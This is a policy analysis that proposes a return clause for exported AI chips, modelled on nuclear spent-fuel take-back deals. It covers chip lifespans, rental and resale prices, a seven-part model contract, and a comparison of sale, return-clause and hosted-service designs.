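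The exporter can tolerate losing a few chips, though. Two of Bushehr's fuel assemblies contain enough plutonium for a bomb, so inspectors have to account for every one. A single missing chip matters little, because training a large AI model takes thousands working together. American rules now reflect this. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires a licence when foreign data centres give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H200s, or 750 of the older H100s. By that standard, a buyer who returned 9,900 of 10,000 chips would keep too few to worry Washington much.

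Receiving chips is also much simpler than receiving fuel. Russia needed special casks, transit agreements, a storage pool and a reprocessing plant, and it often lacked at least one of them. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which weigh about 160 tonnes at roughly 130 kilograms each, or two loads for a large cargo aircraft. To receive them, the exporter needs a secure warehouse, equipment to identify and test the chips, and a shredder.

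The 25% US tariff on H200s could still obstruct returns. Washington would have to exempt returning chips, or the exporter would have to collect them outside the United States.

### How long chips last and what old ones are worth

A return clause has to set a date for the return. Nuclear fuel has a natural one because an assembly is used up after about five years in the reactor, but chips have no comparable point at which their use ends.

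Studies of chip failures measure how often chips break down, not how long they last. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large computing system with several generations of Nvidia chips. It estimated that bigger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures, or 500 to 2,000 spares for an owner who needs 10,000 working chips. Presumably a restart or repair fixes many of these failures, so the estimate doesn't show how many chips fail permanently. But failures are common enough that a buyer could plausibly claim that a missing chip had failed and been scrapped.

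Until late 2025, many analysts expected chips to lose their value long before they stopped working. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that in 2024 an unnamed Google architect estimated their service life at one to three years. The investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of assuming that chips would last five or six years, and so understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

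In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar argued that an operator short of electricity can gain by replacing old chips that still work, because Nvidia releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months and each does much more work per watt. He also thought there were too few buyers for all the old chips, partly because a buyer needs a data centre to put them in. He cited rental prices, which he considered a good guide to resale value. The rent for an H100 had fallen about 70% from its peak of more than $8 an hour. On 17 December 2025 it was $2.10, and the rent for an A100, released in 2020, was $1.35.

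Rents then rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. Some customers renewed contracts from two or three years earlier at the original rate. In May, Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that rents had risen since January by 20% for the H100 and nearly 15% for the A100. In August, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, announced an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the model came out.

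Companies that sell or rent out chips have an interest in this story, but other sources point the same way. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H200 rents had risen 160% since January 2026 and H100 rents 35%. Sources disagree about the level of rents. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) takes the $2.74 from an index of actual deals in mid-October and compares it with a median advertised rate of $3.53. Both are well above the rents of late 2025. Kshirsagar's argument about electricity could still prove right once the supply of new chips catches up with demand, but nobody drafting a clause in 2026 could safely assume that a five-year-old chip will be worthless.

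Resale prices are harder to find. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) lists asking prices for the smaller version of the A100. New cards cost $10,000 to $12,000, refurbished ones about $7,800, and used ones $2,000 to $4,000 according to one Reddit commenter. Laurent warns that these figures do not establish a market-wide discount. Hashrate Index, a trade site, also reports a large gap between refurbished and used H100s and says hard price data is scarce.

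Based on the Reddit figures, a used A100 sells for between 17% and 40% of the new price. The earlier example assumed that a $30,000 chip would be worth $6,000, or 20%, after five years, which is plausible but towards the low end. An A100 that earned $1.35 an hour all year would bring in about $11,800. Electricity would cost perhaps 10 cents an hour, while idle time, staff and the data centre would cost much more.

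Prices in China are far higher. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* quotes a person familiar with the market as saying that sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server by the end of October 2026. That is about $112,500 a chip, three times the price a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes a Chinese university's purchase that month, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, about $65,600. These were probably new chips, but old ones are likely to carry a premium too. Export controls make chips scarce and therefore valuable in the countries from which the exporting government would most like to recover them.

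### A model clause

The clause below is for a sale to a private company. It would appear in both the export licence and the sales contract, so that a foreign court might enforce it. The amounts come from the earlier example.

1. The buyer shall return every chip within 60 days of the fifth anniversary of its delivery. This duty continues after the export licence expires.
2. The exporter and the buyer shall keep a list of the serial number and location of every chip, including failed chips and their replacements. An independent inspector shall check the chips against the list every three months.
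3. Before delivery, the buyer shall deposit $8,170 per chip with a bank outside the buyer's country. The bank shall repay the deposit with interest when the buyer returns the chip. If the buyer misses the deadline, the bank shall pay the money into a fund for recovering missing chips, which neither party controls.
4. If the buyer cannot ship a chip, it may destroy the chip at an approved site while the inspector watches and records the serial number. The bank shall then repay the deposit.
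5. Once the first chips fall due, the exporter shall supply new chips only in exchange for chips that the buyer has returned or destroyed.
6. The exporter shall accept the chips at [name and address of warehouse] and pay for their transport. If it has not issued a receipt 30 days after a chip arrives, or refuses to take the chip, the buyer may destroy the chip under part 4.
7. All the chips fall due within 30 days if the buyer sells or moves a chip without permission, gives a prohibited user access to it, or refuses an inspection. Only the licensing authority may waive any part of this clause.

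The most obvious lesson of Bushehr is to set a fixed date for return. About 210 tonnes of spent fuel accumulated there without putting either side clearly in breach. The programme to collect Soviet research-reactor fuel did have a deadline, and officials hurried to meet it. Five years is a compromise, and the parties could reasonably choose three or seven. If the chips were due back when the buyer no longer needed them, as American law provides for donated weapons, the buyer would control the timing, and CoreWeave's contract suggests how long the wait might be.

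Nuclear treaties can work without a list because a reactor's output shows roughly how much fuel it has used. There is no similar way to estimate how many chips a company should still have. The inspector also has to check the chip itself, not just its label. Recent Nvidia chips contain a secret key, fixed at the factory, that lets a working chip prove its identity. A dead chip cannot do this, so someone would have to examine it by hand, and a buyer who reported hundreds of dead chips would warrant closer inspection. The Czech research institute took similar care by writing the quality checks on its returning waste into the contract decades before the waste was due.

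No nuclear agreement described so far includes a deposit, but Bulgaria negotiated when its spent fuel ponds were nearly full, which shows the risk of leaving payment terms until later. The chip deposit is the interest-bearing one from the earlier example, which grows to $12,000 by the return date. A bank holds it so that the exporter has no reason to reject good chips.

A buyer whose chips cannot leave the country can still keep its promise through certified destruction, since a shredder can destroy a chip within seconds. Spent fuel cannot be destroyed, so Bulgaria did not have this option when Moldova held up its trains, or when war later stopped its shipments altogether. Because the exporter loses the resale value of destroyed chips, the clause allows destruction only for chips that the buyer cannot ship. The inspector has to identify each chip before it is shredded, since nobody can do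 so afterwards.

Part 5 builds on Russia's one success with Iran. Russia withheld the first fuel for Bushehr until Iran signed a return agreement, and a chip exporter can likewise withhold new chips until the buyer returns old ones. A one-for-one exchange would stop the buyer from expanding, so the contract might allow two or three new chips for each old one. The American cap on H200 exports to China would also have to credit returned chips.

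A chip could also be made to need something from its exporter after the sale, much as a reactor needs reload fuel. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes easier export terms for chips with built-in security features. In its draft rule text, one such feature is an operating licence on the chip itself. If the exporter revoked the licence, the chip would run much more slowly, so the exporter would have less need to get it back. But Burga expects some of these features to take years of research, and he would not rely on them in China or Russia, whose governments might be able to defeat them.

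The clause names a warehouse because Lithuania's supplier promised to take back fuel that it had no plant to process. A buyer can inspect the warehouse before signing. If the exporter's government later closes it, the buyer can destroy the chips and recover its money.

Part 7 resembles the American right to demand nuclear supplies back after a weapons test. The agreement with India left room to argue about when that right applied, so the model clause lists events that an inspector can observe. The clause omits the Bushehr agreement's condition that the transfer must comply with the buyer's own law.

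American regulators have recently claimed more power over chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule can apply to chips in a foreign data centre if the owner later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters have to warn their customers of this possibility. The rule is a useful precedent for a duty that begins after delivery, but its legal basis may be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to hold that providing computing power fell outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill giving it authority over remote access.

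### Ten thousand chips under three designs

Suppose a company orders 10,000 chips at $30,000 each. That order size is realistic, because several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about that many H200s in the months before November 2026, according to CNA.

In an ordinary sale, the buyer pays $300 million, and the exporting government may offer to buy the chips back later. Under the model clause, the buyer pays about $259 million, because it has to give the chips up after five years, plus a deposit of about $82 million. The initial payment is therefore about $341 million, and the buyer gets $120 million back if it returns everything. Under a hosted service, the chips stay in the provider's data centre in the United States or an allied country, and the customer pays rent. Renting 10,000 H100s around the clock at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $240 million a year, including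 power, buildings and staff.

| Event | Sale with a later buyback | Sale with the model clause | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer resells 2,000 chips in year three | The government may never notice | An inspector notices within three months, and the buyer loses $20.6 million in deposits | The customer has no chips to sell, but may sublet its access |
| Smugglers take 1,000 chips in year one | The government may never notice | An inspector notices, but the chips have gone; the buyer loses $8.8 million | The customer has no chips to smuggle |
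| The buyer's government forbids the return in a crisis | The chips stay | The chips stay, and the buyer loses $120 million | The provider cuts off access |
| The supplier's government changes its policy | The buyer keeps the chips | Washington may drop the clause or stop supplying new chips | The customer may lose the service |
| The value of old chips rises by 160% | The buyback costs $156 million instead of $60 million | The buyer probably keeps the chips | The provider owns the more valuable chips |

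The clause works reasonably well against resale in year three. The deposit has grown to about $10,300 a chip by then, so an unauthorised buyer would have to pay the owner that much on top of the value of two more years of use. That should usually be enough to prevent resale within the owner's country, where prices are closer together. It may not prevent resale to China, where chips can sell for far more than $10,300 above the ordinary price.

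Smuggling in year one is harder to prevent. A smuggler who never intends to return a chip loses the $8,170 deposit but benefits from the lower selling price, which assumes the chip will be returned. The clause therefore raises the smuggler's cost by only about $4,090, from $30,000 to $34,090, which hardly matters to someone who can sell the chip in China for $65,000 or more. The threat of losing future supply does little to deter smugglers either. Burga points out that they can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. A deposit large enough to deter them would drive honest buyers away. The exporter would do better to investigate the customer before the sale and check the chips soon after delivery.

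A hosted service avoids this problem, although a prohibited company can still use it through another customer. AI Frontiers notes that ByteDance and Alibaba already use large numbers of American chips in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre offering 10,000 chips to a Chinese-owned customer would reach about thirteen times the licensing threshold, and it has to find out who owns its customers.

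In a crisis, the clause can make refusing to return the chips expensive, but it can't prevent a refusal. The buyer loses its deposit even if it wanted to comply and its government forbade the return. This seems harsh, but an exception would let any government protect its companies by issuing an order. A hosted service is much stronger in a crisis if the data centre is outside the buyer's country. If it is inside, the government can seize the chips, leaving the provider no better off than a seller.

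The history of the H200 gives some idea of how often the supplier's policy can change. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that on 17 November, ten months after the January rule opened the way for sales to China, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping such chips there, without giving a reason. A five-year clause would have to last through several changes like these. If Washington stopped the supply of new chips in year four, the deposit would be the buyer's only reason to return the old ones.

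Hosted customers are the most exposed to such changes. The November rule gave data centres that were already serving Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. A company that expects rules like this will want to own its chips, even at a higher price.

The last event depends on how far prices rise. If resale values had followed the 35% increase in H100 rents, a $6,000 chip would be worth $8,100, and the buyer would return it to recover the $12,000 deposit. If they had followed the 160% increase for the H200, the chip would be worth $15,600. The buyer would gain $3,600 a chip, or $36 million in total, by keeping the chips and giving up the deposit. It would return them only if losing access to new chips would cost it more than that.

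A hosted service gives the supplier the most control in four of the five cases, but it gives the customer the least security. Some governments and companies will refuse it because they do not want to depend on a data centre abroad. For them, the choice is between a sale with a return clause and a sale without one.

### Objections

Buyers may turn to Chinese chips if American ones come with a deposit and inspections, but they have limited scope to do so in the short run. AI Frontiers estimated Huawei's 2025 production at 805,000 AI chips, well below Chinese demand, and noted that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest. Huawei was not exporting AI chips at the time. In China, government policy matters more than the terms of sale, since Beijing was already holding back H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology.

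The objection will be stronger by the early 2030s, when chips sold in 2026 would be due for return. If good Chinese chips are widely available by then, the threat to stop supplying American ones will be less effective, although the old American chips should also be worth less to their owners.

If a return clause covered only the H200, some customers would also switch to weaker American chips that carry no such condition. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion, or roughly $11,700 each. Such substitution may be acceptable for security, but exporters would have to work out how many weak chips can replace a strong one.

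A chip does most of its useful work before it goes back. Suppose it could run for nine years, as some A100s apparently will, and that the usefulness of an hour of its computing halves every two years. By the end of year five it has delivered 86% of its lifetime value, so returning it then removes only 14%. Returning it after three years would remove 32%, but the buyer would want a much larger discount, since H100s of about that age were renting at their original rates in early 2026. A return also cannot undo a model already trained on the chip. A government worried mainly about the first two years should refuse the sale or insist on hosting. The clause would still give it regular inspections and a right to early return from the day of delivery.

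The clause cannot recover chips that have already been smuggled or sold without conditions. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At $30,000 each, that would be at most about 80,000 chips. Only a later offer to buy such chips could bring them back, and buying 80,000 at the price the Chinese university paid would cost more than $5 billion, over twice what Nvidia received. Owners of smuggled chips would also need a promise that they would not be prosecuted. If smugglers came to expect such offers, they would have another reason to bring chips in.

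Nvidia or its distributors probably still own most of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, because Nvidia's reported sales are far too small to account for them all. If so, a return clause could still be added to the contracts before the final buyers take delivery. Nvidia has stopped shipping, so this may not matter unless it resumes.

Finally, a hostile government can ignore the clause. It would lose the deposit, but $120 million is little to a government that wants 10,000 working chips in a crisis. Burga would exclude China and Russia from his own conditional export scheme, and the same limit makes sense for return clauses. They are better suited to countries that want American chips for many years but where Washington fears resale or diversion.

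The November rule withdrew the Biden administration's diffusion rule but introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security could attach a return clause to these licences. The clause would not cover companies with American parents, however, because the rule exempts them from the new requirement if the exporter reports the sale.
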